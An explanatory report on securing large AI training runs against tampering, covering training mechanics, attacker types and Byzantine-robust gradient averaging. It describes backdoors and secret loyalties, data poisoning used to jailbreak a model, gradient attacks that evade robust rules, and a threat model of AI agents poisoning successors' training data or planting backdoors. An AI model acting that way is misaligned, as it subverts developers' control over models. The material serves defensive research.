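# Protecting large AI training runs from tampering by insiders and compromised machines

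## How a large training run works and who could tamper with it

Companies build large AI models in training runs. Over weeks of computation, thousands of chips adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model predicts its training data well. A run has integrity if nobody has changed its data, code, machines or weights secretly or without authorisation. Many people can affect at least one of these. Engineers edit the code, technicians from other companies maintain the machines, and strangers write the web pages that end up in the data. AI systems also now do part of the engineering. Researchers have proposed three kinds of technical protection: rules for combining the machines' results that tolerate some false ones, training methods that tolerate some malicious data, and ways of verifying that a run followed its declared plan. The protection each offers depends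 on where in the run an attacker gets in.

### One training step

Given any stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training repeats one operation, the training step, up to hundreds of thousands of times. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes each phase of this step.

A training step begins with a batch of text, typically one to ten million tokens. In the forward pass, the batch goes through the model's layers in order, each transforming the previous layer's output, and the last layer produces probabilities for the next token at each position. The error, or loss, measures how badly these probabilities fit the real text. For each token, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and one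 in a hundred gives 4.6.

The backward pass then runs through the layers from last to first and computes, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight moved slightly. The resulting list of numbers is the gradient. It has one entry per weight, so a model with a trillion weights has a gradient with a trillion entries. A whole batch rarely fits into the chips' memory at once, and each chip therefore processes its share in portions and adds up the gradients. The machines average their gradients with one another, and the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes, moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. In the simplest version, with n machines,

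new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) / n

where g₁ is the gradient from machine 1, and so on, and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the length of the move.

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a model with about a trillion weights, describes a run that used 8,192 GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, and 30 trillion tokens in batches of 134 million. That works out to about 224,000 steps, which took roughly three weeks, judging by the overheads in the report. The optimiser, AdamW, follows a running average of recent gradients. Under Microsoft's settings, each gradient's influence on that average shrinks by 5 percent per step, so a false gradient would still have half its initial influence about fourteen steps later. Microsoft also clips the gradient, scaling it down to a length of 1.0 whenever it is longer than that, which limits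 the size of a bad gradient but doesn't change its direction.

The training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of everything it needs to resume after a failure. Microsoft's checkpoints hold the weights, the optimiser's running averages, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generators, among other things, so a restarted run continues exactly as the interrupted one would have. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a run on 504 GPUs, counts 523 checkpoint events in 55 days, or nine to ten a day. An attacker who can overwrite a checkpoint can replace the model. Investigators can use the same files to see what the weights were when each checkpoint was saved.

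### Data parallelism and pipeline parallelism

No single chip can hold a large model in training. Storing 100 billion weights takes about 200 gigabytes, and Avesani and colleagues estimate that training takes four to ten times as much memory as the model itself. Engineers therefore divide the work, mainly in the two ways below. The pipeline example comes from *OptPipe* (2025) and splits a 32-layer model across four GPUs.

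```
DATA PARALLELISM: same model, different data

  data A → [layers 1–32] → gradient A ┐
  data B → [layers 1–32] → gradient B ┼→ average → same update
  data C → [layers 1–32] → gradient C ┘            in every copy

PIPELINE PARALLELISM: same data, different layers

  data → [1–8] → [9–16] → [17–24] → [25–32] → error
         GPU 1    GPU 2     GPU 3     GPU 4
         ← ← ← gradients travel back ← ← ←
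```

Under data parallelism, each worker (a machine or group of machines that computes a share of each training step) holds a complete copy of the model. Avesani and colleagues describe a small example with eight GPUs, a model of about 128 million weights and a batch of 524,288 tokens. Each GPU processes 65,536 tokens and computes its own gradient of about 256 megabytes. A network operation called AllReduce then averages the eight gradients and returns the result to all eight GPUs, which apply the same update so their copies stay identical. This is efficient, but it also means that any tampering that affects the average affects every copy of the model.

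Under pipeline parallelism, each worker holds only some of the model's layers. It receives intermediate results from the previous worker, applies its layers and sends the output to the next. In the backward pass, gradients travel the opposite way. No other machine in the pipeline does the same computation, so a suspicious result cannot be averaged with equivalent results from other workers.

Large runs combine both, usually along with tensor parallelism, in which several GPUs share the arithmetic inside a single layer. *Parallelism Strategy Chaining for Fast Training Convergence* (2026) gives an example with two copies of the model, four pipeline stages per copy and four GPUs per stage, or 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 GPUs. If a worker is the group of GPUs that produces one gradient for the average, that run has two workers of 16 GPUs each. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar,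 Varma et al., 2026) describes a much larger system at Meta, in which each copy of the model occupies thousands of GPUs and a normal step takes about 20 seconds.

The same engineers have had to deal with machines that accidentally return wrong numbers. On a job with about 32,000 GPUs, 37 interruptions came from numerical errors or from silent data corruption, in which a chip miscalculates without reporting an error. The engineers traced all 37 to seven host machines, and some of the investigations took days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million. A jump of that size is conspicuous. An attacker would choose smaller changes, which could well take longer to trace than these accidental faults.

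### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers train a model in several stages. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens. Microsoft drew its pretraining data from the public web, public code on GitHub, books, academic papers and news, and code made up 55 percent of the tokens. A shorter "mid-training" stage followed, with 3.55 trillion tokens weighted towards science, mathematics and code.

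Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions, to shape how the model responds. Microsoft, for example, combined the abilities of three specialist models in one model by fine-tuning it on their worked solutions.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and a program or another model scores each attempt. The training update then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scoring programs and simulated environments take the place of a fixed dataset of correct answers, so anyone who can alter them can alter what the model learns.

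### Integrity, sabotage and subversion

Information security traditionally distinguishes confidentiality, integrity and availability, and *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) applies this distinction to AI. Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality, and flooding a data centre with traffic until it stops responding attacks availability. Planting hidden behaviour in a model breaches integrity, and an attacker can do this without stealing anything or disrupting any service. Banerjee and Aarne argue that integrity receives the least attention because outages cost a company money immediately and the research organisation RAND has already produced a detailed threat model for weight theft.

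Integrity is also especially hard to check during a run. The owner of a finished model can compute a short fingerprint of its weights and compare it with a reference at any time. During training, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, the weights change at every step, so there is no stable reference. The fingerprint changes even when no one has tampered with the run.

They divide attacks on integrity into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes the trained model worse: less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Banerjee and Aarne consider it relatively easy to detect, because developers run benchmarks and record the error throughout training, and crude interference such as adding random noise to the weights produces a visible jump. This seems right for heavy damage. It is less convincing for light damage, since a developer whose model comes out slightly weaker than it should have been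 has no untouched copy to compare it with. (Usage varies. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes in a review that Anthropic's "sabotage" reports concern harmful actions that an AI system takes on its own.)

Subversion makes the model serve the attacker while appearing normal. Banerjee and Aarne rank its forms by sophistication. The least sophisticated is a systematic political slant, which testers can find by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the model shows the hidden behaviour only when its input contains a trigger. For example, a coding model might write insecure code only when it meets a certain phrase, or signs that it is working for a government agency. Banerjee and Aarne consider the most serious form to be a secret loyalty, an undisclosed tendency to advance the interests of a particular person or organisation. *AIs with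 Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls that beneficiary the principal, and gives a hostile state and an executive of an AI company as examples.

How close secret loyalties are depends on how broadly the term is defined. Banerjee and Aarne mean a model that schemes for its principal across many kinds of situations without needing a trigger, and they judged that the models of the time could not yet do this. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, used a less demanding definition and built experimental models with narrow loyalties. Audits that only questioned the models did not reliably expose these loyalties.

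### Four attackers

Banerjee and Aarne sort attackers by who they are: nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations. Sorting them by what they can tamper with is more useful for comparing technical defences, because a rule for averaging gradients works the same way whether a false gradient comes from a spy or a broken chip. Vassilev, of the US standards agency NIST, uses such a scheme for attacks on machine learning in general, treating control over the training set, the model and the source code as separate capabilities. For a large training run, four cases cover most of the possibilities.

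**An outsider who can only place data** publishes web pages or code and waits for the developer to collect them. In 2025, according to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and users could then bypass the model's safety restrictions. The outsider cannot see the developer's filters or control which documents pass them, though in experiments a few hundred documents have been enough to plant a backdoor. Data for the later stages of training is mostly private and out of reach, but if a company trains on user feedback, an outsider can use the product and give bad answers a "thumbs up".

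**Someone who controls some of the machines** may be a hacker who has infected part of the cluster or a technician at the company that operates it. They can change what those machines compute and send, but not the official code or the stored dataset. The AI developer often does not own the building. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) names a site run with Oracle in Texas, and Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers, as places where the company trains frontier models. It also reports that operators rebooted four network switches during a training run without needing to coordinate with the teams running the jobs. This is good for reliability, but it also means that people can work on equipment close to a live run without the training team taking part. Researchers call a machine under hostile control Byzantine, meaning that it may send anything, including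 values chosen to deceive.

**An employee, or someone using an employee's account, who can change code, data or settings** has a much wider reach, because every machine runs the same code. One altered line affects the whole cluster and leaves no honest majority of machines. An employee can also study the data filters and write poisoned examples that pass them, add examples to the private fine-tuning data, or replace a checkpoint with a model trained elsewhere. Banerjee and Aarne worry about both junior engineers, who handle the data and weights every day with little visibility, and executives, who can override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. Outsiders can also gain this kind of access. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* predicts that several states will have covert insider access to the leading AI companies by the time AI research is automated.

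**An AI agent could also tamper with a training run**, because developers now give AI systems many of an engineer's permissions. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic's researchers use an unreleased model to write software and generate AI training data. Anthropic's risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview lists ways such a system could do harm, including poisoning the training data of future models and planting backdoors in code to help those models. An agent may do this because its training gave it goals that its developer did not intend, or because somebody subverted it earlier. In the second case, a secret loyalty could pass from one model to its successor through the training data that the older model writes. The agent has the technical ability to do what an employee can, but the threat of prison, which Banerjee and Aarne count as some deterrent for employees, does not apply to it.

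### An imaginary run

Suppose a company trains a model with 1,000 data-parallel workers, of which 10 are compromised, and nobody at the company knows which ten. Each worker holds a full copy of the model and processes a thousandth of every batch. With batches as large as Microsoft's, that is about 134,000 tokens per worker and step. The ordinary average is then

(sum of 990 honest gradients + sum of 10 arbitrary ones) / 1,000

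The attacker supplies 1 percent of the terms but can control more than 1 percent of the result, because the formula doesn't limit the size of a term.

A thousand workers is a round number, and it is high for the very largest models. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs with 2,500 to each copy of the model would have only 40 workers, so a single bad one would make up 2.5 percent. Treating a worker as wholly honest or wholly hostile is also a simplification. In the system that Salpekar and colleagues describe, each GPU exchanges gradients only with the GPUs in the same position in other copies. One compromised GPU can therefore directly falsify only its own slice of the gradient, though it can disturb the rest through the intermediate results it passes on.

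The figure of 10 in 1,000 applies only to an attacker who controls machines. If an outsider has slipped poisoned documents into the dataset, all 1,000 machines may be uncompromised, and they will correctly compute gradients from the poisoned text. If an employee or an AI agent has changed the training code, all 1,000 will run the changed version.

The three families of methods address different attackers. Robust averaging addresses someone who controls some of the machines. It replaces the ordinary average with a rule that limits the influence of a dishonest minority of workers. Training methods that tolerate poisoned data address outsiders, as well as employees or agents who only add a limited number of bad examples. Verification checks whether a run followed its training specification, which consists of the declared starting weights, data, data order, code, settings and random seeds. An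 auditor can do this by recomputing parts of the run, checking a cryptographic proof, or relying on chips that sign statements about the software they are running. Verification addresses employees and agents who secretly depart from the specification, and machines that do not compute what it prescribes. The developer's ordinary security measures, such as access controls and code review, have to control who may write or change the specification itself.

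## False gradients and averaging rules that resist them

To control the plain average, an attacker does not need ten of the 1,000 machines in the imaginary run. One is enough. Suppose the attacker controls only the last machine and wants the average to equal some vector U. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, showed that this machine only has to send

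gₙ = n × U − (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ₋₁)

Averaging divides the first term by n, which leaves U, and the second term cancels everything the honest machines sent. If five honest machines send numbers that add up to 5, an attacker with a sixth machine who wants an average of −10 sends −65. Giving the machines different fixed weights doesn't help, because the same cancellation works for any weighted sum that gives the attacker a nonzero weight. The proof assumes that the attacker can see the other gradients, but an attacker who can't see them can still ruin a step by sending an enormous vector. Clipping the average, as Microsoft does, would not correct its direction.

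Researchers have therefore looked for other ways of combining gradients, called Byzantine-robust aggregation rules. Most of this work assumes an honest central server that receives one gradient from each of n workers, up to f of which are Byzantine. The attackers can coordinate, and they usually know everything the honest workers send.

### An example with seven values

Take a model with a single weight, so that each gradient is a single number. Five honest workers send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. They differ because each worker processed different text, and their average is 1.0. Two attackers both send −10. The average of all seven values is (5 − 20) / 7, or about −2.1, which has the wrong sign and moves the weight in the wrong direction. The median is the fourth value in order of size:

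−10, −10, 0.8, **0.9**, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2

If the attackers send 0.8 instead, the median is again 0.9:

0.8, 0.8, 0.8, **0.9**, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2

The two attackers cannot push the median below 0.9 or above 1.1, whatever they send. The bias, which is the distance between the combined gradient and the average of the honest workers' gradients, is therefore at most 0.1. The server does not need to identify the attackers to get this bound. When they send 0.8, it could not identify them from these numbers, because an honest worker also sent 0.8.

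The plain average of the second set is 0.94, closer to 1.0 than the median. A robust rule can therefore do worse than no defence against attackers who make only small changes, and this has mattered in practice.

The median stops protecting the run once half the workers are Byzantine. With four attackers against the same five honest workers, the lowest possible median is 0.8, which is still an honest value. With five against five, the attackers can move it as far as they like. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) points out that no other rule avoids this limit. A server that receives one answer from half the workers and a different answer from the other half cannot tell which half is honest.

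### Five rules for real gradients

There are several ways to extend the median from single numbers to whole gradients, whose entries are also called coordinates. The simplest is to treat every weight separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules of this type. The coordinate-wise median computes, for each weight j,

rⱼ = median(g₁ⱼ, g₂ⱼ, …, gₙⱼ)

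where gᵢⱼ is the value that worker i sent for weight j. The trimmed mean sorts the same n values, removes the k largest and the k smallest, and averages the rest:

rⱼ = (sum of the n − 2k middle values) / (n − 2k)

The trimmed mean uses more of the honest workers' information than the median does, but the developer has to choose k in advance and set it to at least the number of attackers. Setting k much too high needlessly discards honest values.

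The geometric median treats each gradient as a point in a space with one dimension per weight. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the gradients:

r = the z that minimises ‖g₁ − z‖ + ‖g₂ − z‖ + … + ‖gₙ − z‖

The ordinary average minimises the sum of the squared distances, and squaring gives faraway points a much stronger pull. Minimising the sum of the plain distances instead makes every point pull equally hard at any distance. No direct formula gives the result, so the usual method starts from a guess and repeatedly takes a weighted average, giving each gradient less weight the further it lies from the current guess. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, got good results with three times as much communication as a plain average needs.

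Blanchard and colleagues took a different approach and selected one worker's gradient. An obvious way to do this is to take the gradient with the smallest total squared distance to all the others, but two attackers can defeat it. One sends a vector so remote that it drags the centre of all the gradients away from the honest ones, and the other sends exactly that centre. Their rule, Krum, prevents this by ignoring distant gradients:

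1. For each worker i, find the n − f − 2 gradients closest to gᵢ.
2. Add up the squared distances from gᵢ to these neighbours. This sum is the worker's score.
3. Use the gradient with the lowest score and discard the rest.

Krum wastes a great deal of work. In a run with 1,000 workers, each step would use the computation of one worker and throw away that of the other 999. MultiKrum instead averages the m gradients with the lowest scores. Practitioners have long preferred it, according to Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, who supplied the first proof that it is robust. Their guarantee is best when m = n − f, which means averaging as many gradients as there are honest workers. (They also count neighbours slightly differently, scoring each gradient against the n − f closest, itself included.)

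The table shows the result of applying each rule to the seven values. It also gives the number of basic operations each rule needs per step for a model with d weights, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors.

| Rule | Byzantine workers tolerated | Cost | Result if attackers send −10 | Result if attackers send 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | none | n × d | −2.14 | 0.94 |
| Coordinate-wise median | fewer than n/2 | n × d | 0.90 | 0.90 |
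| Trimmed mean (k = 2) | up to k, with k below n/2 | n × d | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Geometric median | fewer than n/2 | n × d | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Krum | fewer than (n − 2)/2 | n² × d | 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 (a tie) | 0.80 |
| MultiKrum (m = 5) | fewer than n/2 | n² × d | 1.00 | 0.86 |

In *Geometric Median in Nearly Linear Time*, Cohen, Lee and colleagues (2016) found the first algorithm that computes the geometric median to high accuracy in nearly linear time. Blanchard and colleagues proved Krum's tolerance bound, and *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) raised it to the full n/2 with a small change to the rule.

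MultiKrum recovers the honest average exactly under the crude attack, since it drops both false values and averages the five honest ones. Krum does worst against the subtle attack because the two attackers and the honest worker at 0.8 sent identical numbers, so the distances between them are zero and they get the lowest score. Krum treats closeness to other gradients as a sign of honesty, but attackers can easily create that closeness by sending the same values.

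All five rules could tolerate far more than ten Byzantine workers in 1,000. The computation and communication they require are a more serious obstacle. For a model with a trillion weights, the coordinate-wise median has to find the middle of 1,000 values a trillion times per step. Krum compares 499,500 pairs of workers, and each comparison covers a trillion entries. The GPUs could share this arithmetic, but AllReduce, the network operation that normally averages gradients, adds them together as they travel through the network. No machine ends up with the individual gradients needed to compute a median, so engineers would have to replace AllReduce with an exchange that keeps them separate.

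AllReduce also has no trusted server to combine the updates. The workers do the adding themselves, so a compromised worker could falsify the combined result as well as its own input. Pillutla and colleagues explicitly exclude this case. Their method tolerates devices that send corrupted updates, as long as those devices carry out the averaging correctly.

### Accuracy with mild attackers and with none

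Yin and colleagues tested the median and the trimmed mean on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, using a simple classifier and 40 machines. Two of the machines, or 5 percent, trained on false labels in which 0 became 9, 1 became 8, and so on. With the plain average, accuracy fell from 88.0 to 76.8 percent. The median restored it to 87.2 percent and the trimmed mean to 86.9 percent. This was a gentle test, because the two bad machines followed the training procedure correctly on wrong data and were not programmed to get around the rule.

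Robust rules can also do harm when nobody is attacking. A median equals an average only if the values are spread evenly around their centre. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) give an example of a lopsided distribution with an average of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26. Adding more workers doesn't close this gap. They also trained on a version of MNIST in which half the images belonged to one class, a quarter to a second, an eighth to a third, and so on. There were 16 workers, all honest, and each processed one image per step. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum never got beyond 75 percent accuracy, the combined share of the two largest classes, because they treated the gradients from the other eight classes as outliers. The trimmed mean did not have this problem.

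Karimireddy and colleagues expect lopsided gradients especially in language tasks. A language model has to learn many things that rarely come up in its data, so a rule that discards unusual gradients could make it worse in ways that would barely show in its overall error. Large batches reduce this danger. When each worker averages over 134,000 tokens, as in the imaginary run, its gradient reflects both common and rare material, and the workers' gradients are spread much more evenly than those from single images.

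### Attacks inside the honest spread

In 2019, two groups showed that attackers can do a lot of damage with gradients close to the honest ones. The first defences were based on the assumption that they couldn't.

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, calculated how far attackers can move a median while staying among the honest values. Suppose 24 of 50 workers are Byzantine. A majority is 26, so the attackers need two honest workers who happen, by chance, to have sent even more extreme values than they did. If the honest values follow a bell curve, about 4 percent of them lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the average, and 4 percent of 50 is two. All 24 attackers therefore send

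average + 1.75 × standard deviation

for every weight, and this value becomes the median. The calculation is slightly optimistic, because only 26 of the workers are honest and 4 percent of 26 is about one. In their experiments they used smaller shifts, of at most 1.5 standard deviations.

The attackers can estimate the average and the standard deviation without spying on anyone, using the correct gradients that their own machines compute. This works especially well inside a data centre, where every worker draws its text from the same shuffled dataset.

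Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, with 51 workers. Their model reached 59.6 percent accuracy without an attack. When a fifth of the workers shifted every value by one standard deviation, accuracy fell relative to that figure by 66 percent under Krum, 45 percent under the trimmed mean, and 52 percent under Bulyan, which takes the trimmed mean of candidates chosen by Krum. It fell by only 28 percent under the plain average. The plain average diluted the small shift among all the workers, while the robust rules tended to select the attackers' values or give them extra weight. The plain average is still unsafe, because a single attacker could send an enormous vector instead.

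They also used the permitted range to plant a backdoor, which is subversion rather than sabotage. The attackers trained a copy of the model to put any image with a bright square in its upper-left corner into one particular class. They then adjusted the resulting values so that none was more than 0.2 standard deviations from the average. With 12 of 51 workers Byzantine, the CIFAR-10 results were:

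| Rule | Accuracy on normal images | Images with the square put in the attackers' class |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, plain average | 59.6% | – |
| Plain average | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Krum | 52.5% | 95.1% |
| Bulyan | 51.9% | 84.3% |

A developer training a new model would have no reason to expect 59.6 percent and could easily accept 55.6. The plain average resisted this version of the backdoor, but in another experiment on MNIST, which used larger shifts, the backdoor worked on every image even under the plain average.

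*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) describes an attack on the direction of the combined gradient. Earlier proofs had shown that a robust rule's result stays within a certain distance of the true gradient. Xie and colleagues pointed out that a result can be close to a short gradient and still point the opposite way, in which case the training step increases the error. Suppose three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The honest values average 0.1, but the median of all five is −0.1, which has the wrong sign even though an honest worker sent it.

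This can happen only when the honest values lie on both sides of zero, and that becomes more common as training goes on. The true gradient shrinks as the model approaches a good solution, while the random differences between workers remain. If the attackers are one short of a majority, they can turn the expected median negative once the true value falls below

standard deviation / √(number of honest workers − 1)

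With 13 honest workers and 12 attackers, this threshold is 0.29 standard deviations.

Defeating Krum required a different version of the attack. The attackers all send the honest average multiplied by a small negative number, such as −0.1. These vectors are short, so they lie fairly close to the honest gradients, and they are identical, so their distance from each other is zero. Both properties give them low scores. In the CIFAR-10 tests, 25 workers trained normally for a while before the attack began. Twelve attackers then defeated the median, and eleven defeated Krum. Krum did withstand opposing vectors ten times as long as the honest average. Its original tests had used long opposing vectors like these, so they didn't expose the weakness.

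*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes both attacks as one formula, which later experiments could use as a standard test:

false gradient = honest average + ζ × a

In both attacks, the false gradient is the honest average plus ζa, where ζ sets the attack's strength. In the attack by Baruch and colleagues, a is the negative of the standard deviation of each coordinate. In the attack by Xie and colleagues, a is the negative of the honest average, so ζ = 1.1 gives a false gradient of −0.1 times the honest average.

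The attackers in these experiments made up between a tenth and nearly half of the workers, except in one test where 5 percent were enough to cut accuracy by a third under Krum. Ten attackers among 1,000 workers can shift a median much less. To form a majority of 501, they need 491 honest workers whose values lie even further from the average than their own. That is almost half of the honest workers, so the attackers have to stay close to the average. The formula in *A Little Is Enough* gives them a maximum shift of about 0.02 standard deviations per step, which could still add up over the hundreds of thousands of steps in a large run.

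### Why the rule needs a memory

Even without attackers, the average of 1,000 gradients has a random error of about 0.03 standard deviations (1/√1,000), enough to hide a push of 0.02 in any single step. However, the random error changes direction at every step and largely cancels out, so its total grows only with the square root of the number of steps. A push that always goes the same way adds up in proportion to the number of steps. After 100 steps, the random errors total about 0.3 standard deviations and the push totals 2.

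The honest gradients do resist the push. As the model moves away from its best weights they pull it back, and it tends to settle where the two forces balance. But it settles in the wrong place. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that any rule which looks at each step in isolation can be left with an error of at least the order of

δ × σ² / μ

where δ is the Byzantine fraction of the workers, σ² is the variance of the honest gradients, and μ measures how sharply the error rises around its minimum. Longer training doesn't remove it. The result covers the coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean, geometric median and Krum, none of which keeps a record of which worker sent what. In a single step, a slightly unusual gradient may simply come from an unusual batch of text. It becomes suspicious only when the same workers deviate in the same direction again and again, and a rule without a memory cannot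 register this.

Their remedy is worker momentum. Each worker keeps a running average of its own gradients and sends that instead of the latest gradient:

mᵢ(new) = β × mᵢ(old) + (1 − β) × gᵢ

With β = 0.99, the running average covers roughly the last 100 steps. Honest workers' random errors mostly cancel over that window, so their variance falls to about a hundredth and the spread between honest workers shrinks to about a tenth. Averaging does not shrink a persistent push, so attackers must now push about a tenth as hard to stay inside the honest spread. If they push harder, they will stand out enough for the server's robust rule to limit them. Worker momentum supplements that rule, and the server still combines the running averages with a median, Krum or something similar.

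Ordinary optimisers, such as AdamW in Microsoft's run, also keep a running average, but they compute it after the workers' gradients have been combined, when it is too late to compare one worker with another. Keeping a separate running average for each worker takes more memory. For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes per weight, each worker needs another two terabytes.

Karimireddy and colleagues paired worker momentum with a new rule, centred clipping. It starts from the previous step's result, v, and limits how far each worker can pull away from it:

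r = v + (1/n) × Σ (mᵢ − v) × min(1, τ / ‖mᵢ − v‖)

A vector within distance τ of v counts in full. If a vector is further away, the server moves it straight towards v until it is τ away, so no worker can move the result by more than τ/n. In the seven-value example, suppose the previous result, v, was 1.0 and τ is 0.3. The two values of −10 then count as 0.7 each, and the result is 0.91. If the attackers send 0.8 instead, the server clips nothing and the result is the plain average, 0.94. Centred clipping keeps rare but honest gradients, shortening only those furthest from v, and its computation grows with n rather than n². In the MNIST test with unequal classes, the model trained with it learned the rare classes.

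To test the combination, Karimireddy and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. Five workers were Byzantine in most tests, and eleven were in tests of the attack from *Fall of Empires*. Without momentum, the attack from *A Little Is Enough* considerably reduced accuracy under every rule, including centred clipping. Momentum improved nearly all the results, and with centred clipping it brought accuracy close to that of a run without attackers. The mathematical guarantee for centred clipping is much weaker than these results. It covers at most 10 percent Byzantine workers, and its error bound contains a factor of 4,000 that no one had tried to reduce.

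*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) describes worker momentum as the leading approach, and researchers have continued to refine it. In the method from *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026), for example, each worker takes a running average of its running average, which further reduces the random error.

Clipping also helps when only some of the workers take part in each step, since attackers may then occasionally be in the majority. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) tests an attack in which the Byzantine workers, when they have a majority, send the vector that leads from the current weights back to the starting weights. None of the robust rules withstood this attack without clipping, but the run recovered when clipping was used, because a bad step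 could then undo only a little of the training. According to the same work, other attacks might hurt a method with clipping more than one without it.

Memory helps only if the same workers stay Byzantine. Karimireddy and colleagues assume a fixed set of Byzantine workers and note that if the set could change at every step, their lower bound would apply to every method, with or without memory. An attacker who has infected part of a cluster and can move between machines comes closer to this case than a single corrupt technician does. According to *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, a long memory also means that a machine's earlier false gradients may still affect the results it sends after it becomes honest again. Engineers who clean a compromised machine would therefore need to reset its running average too.

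Worker momentum also works less well if the workers' data differ systematically, because the honest workers' running averages then drift apart, as *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) explains. This is a serious problem for training across people's phones or across hospitals, but it matters less for a company that shuffles one dataset among its own machines.

The larger uncertainty for such a company is whether these methods work at scale. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) adapts worker momentum to Muon, a newer optimiser, but its language experiments use small models trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, and a model like Microsoft's has nearly four million times as many.

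## High-dimensional gradients and the limits of robust averaging

Worker momentum makes an attacker's persistent push easier to detect, but no averaging rule can remove the attacker's influence completely. A short calculation shows how much error is unavoidable under any rule.

### A limit that applies to every rule

Bareilles and colleagues rate an averaging rule by its robustness coefficient, κ* (kappa star). This is the largest value that the following fraction can take:

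‖rule's result − honest average‖² / (average of ‖honest gradient − honest average‖²)

The numerator is the squared bias and the denominator is the variance of the honest gradients. The maximum covers all possible gradients and every choice of which f of the n workers are Byzantine. Because both parts are squares, the square root of κ* gives the worst possible bias as a share of the honest workers' root-mean-square spread, which is the typical distance of an honest gradient from the honest average. For the plain average, κ* is infinite. For every rule, it is at least

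f / (n − 2f)

An example with ten Byzantine workers among 1,000 shows why. Suppose the model has a single weight, ten workers send 1, and the other 990 send 0. There are two possible explanations:

- The ten workers that sent 1 are the attackers. All 990 honest workers then agree, and the honest average is 0.
- The ten workers that sent 1 are honest, and the attackers are among those that sent 0. In that case 980 honest workers sent 0 and ten sent 1, so the honest average is 10/990, or about 0.0101.

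The server receives the same numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same answer. That answer must be 0, because the honest workers in the first case have a spread of zero, and any error would be infinitely large compared with that. In the second case, 0 is wrong by 0.0101 and the honest spread is 0.1. The bias is therefore about 10 percent of the spread, in line with the formula, which gives √(10/980) = 0.101.

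With 1,000 workers, the ordinary sampling error of the average is about 3 percent of the spread, and in the worst case ten attackers can cause an error roughly three times as large. Adding honest workers shrinks both errors, so their ratio stays close to √f, where f is the number of attackers.

The rules that people actually use have weaker guarantees. Putting n = 1,000 and f = 10 into the bounds that Bareilles and colleagues proved gives the following worst cases:

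| Rule | Worst-case bias, as a share of the honest spread |
|---|---|
| Best conceivable rule | at least 10% |
| MultiKrum, averaging 990 gradients | between 20% and 115% |
| Krum | between 101% and 243% |

Krum's figure is unsurprising because Krum uses one worker's gradient, which typically lies a full spread from the average. For MultiKrum, nobody knows where in the range the true value lies. Bareilles and colleagues leave the exact coefficients of the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median as an open problem.

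### Honest workers with different data

The unavoidable error comes entirely from differences between honest workers. If 990 honest workers all sent the same gradient, any sensible rule would return it. When a company shuffles one dataset among its machines, the differences are random, and the company can reduce them by giving each worker more tokens. Four times as many tokens per worker would halve both the spread of the honest gradients and the worst-case bias.

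Systematic differences don't shrink in this way. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) studied how closely training can approach the average of the honest users' preferred models, where a user's preferred model is the one training would find with enough of that user's data. They proved that with f attackers among n users, no method can guarantee a result closer to this average than f/(n − f) times the largest distance between two honest users' preferred models, however much data everyone supplies. For ten attackers among 1,000 users, that is about 1 percent of the largest distance.

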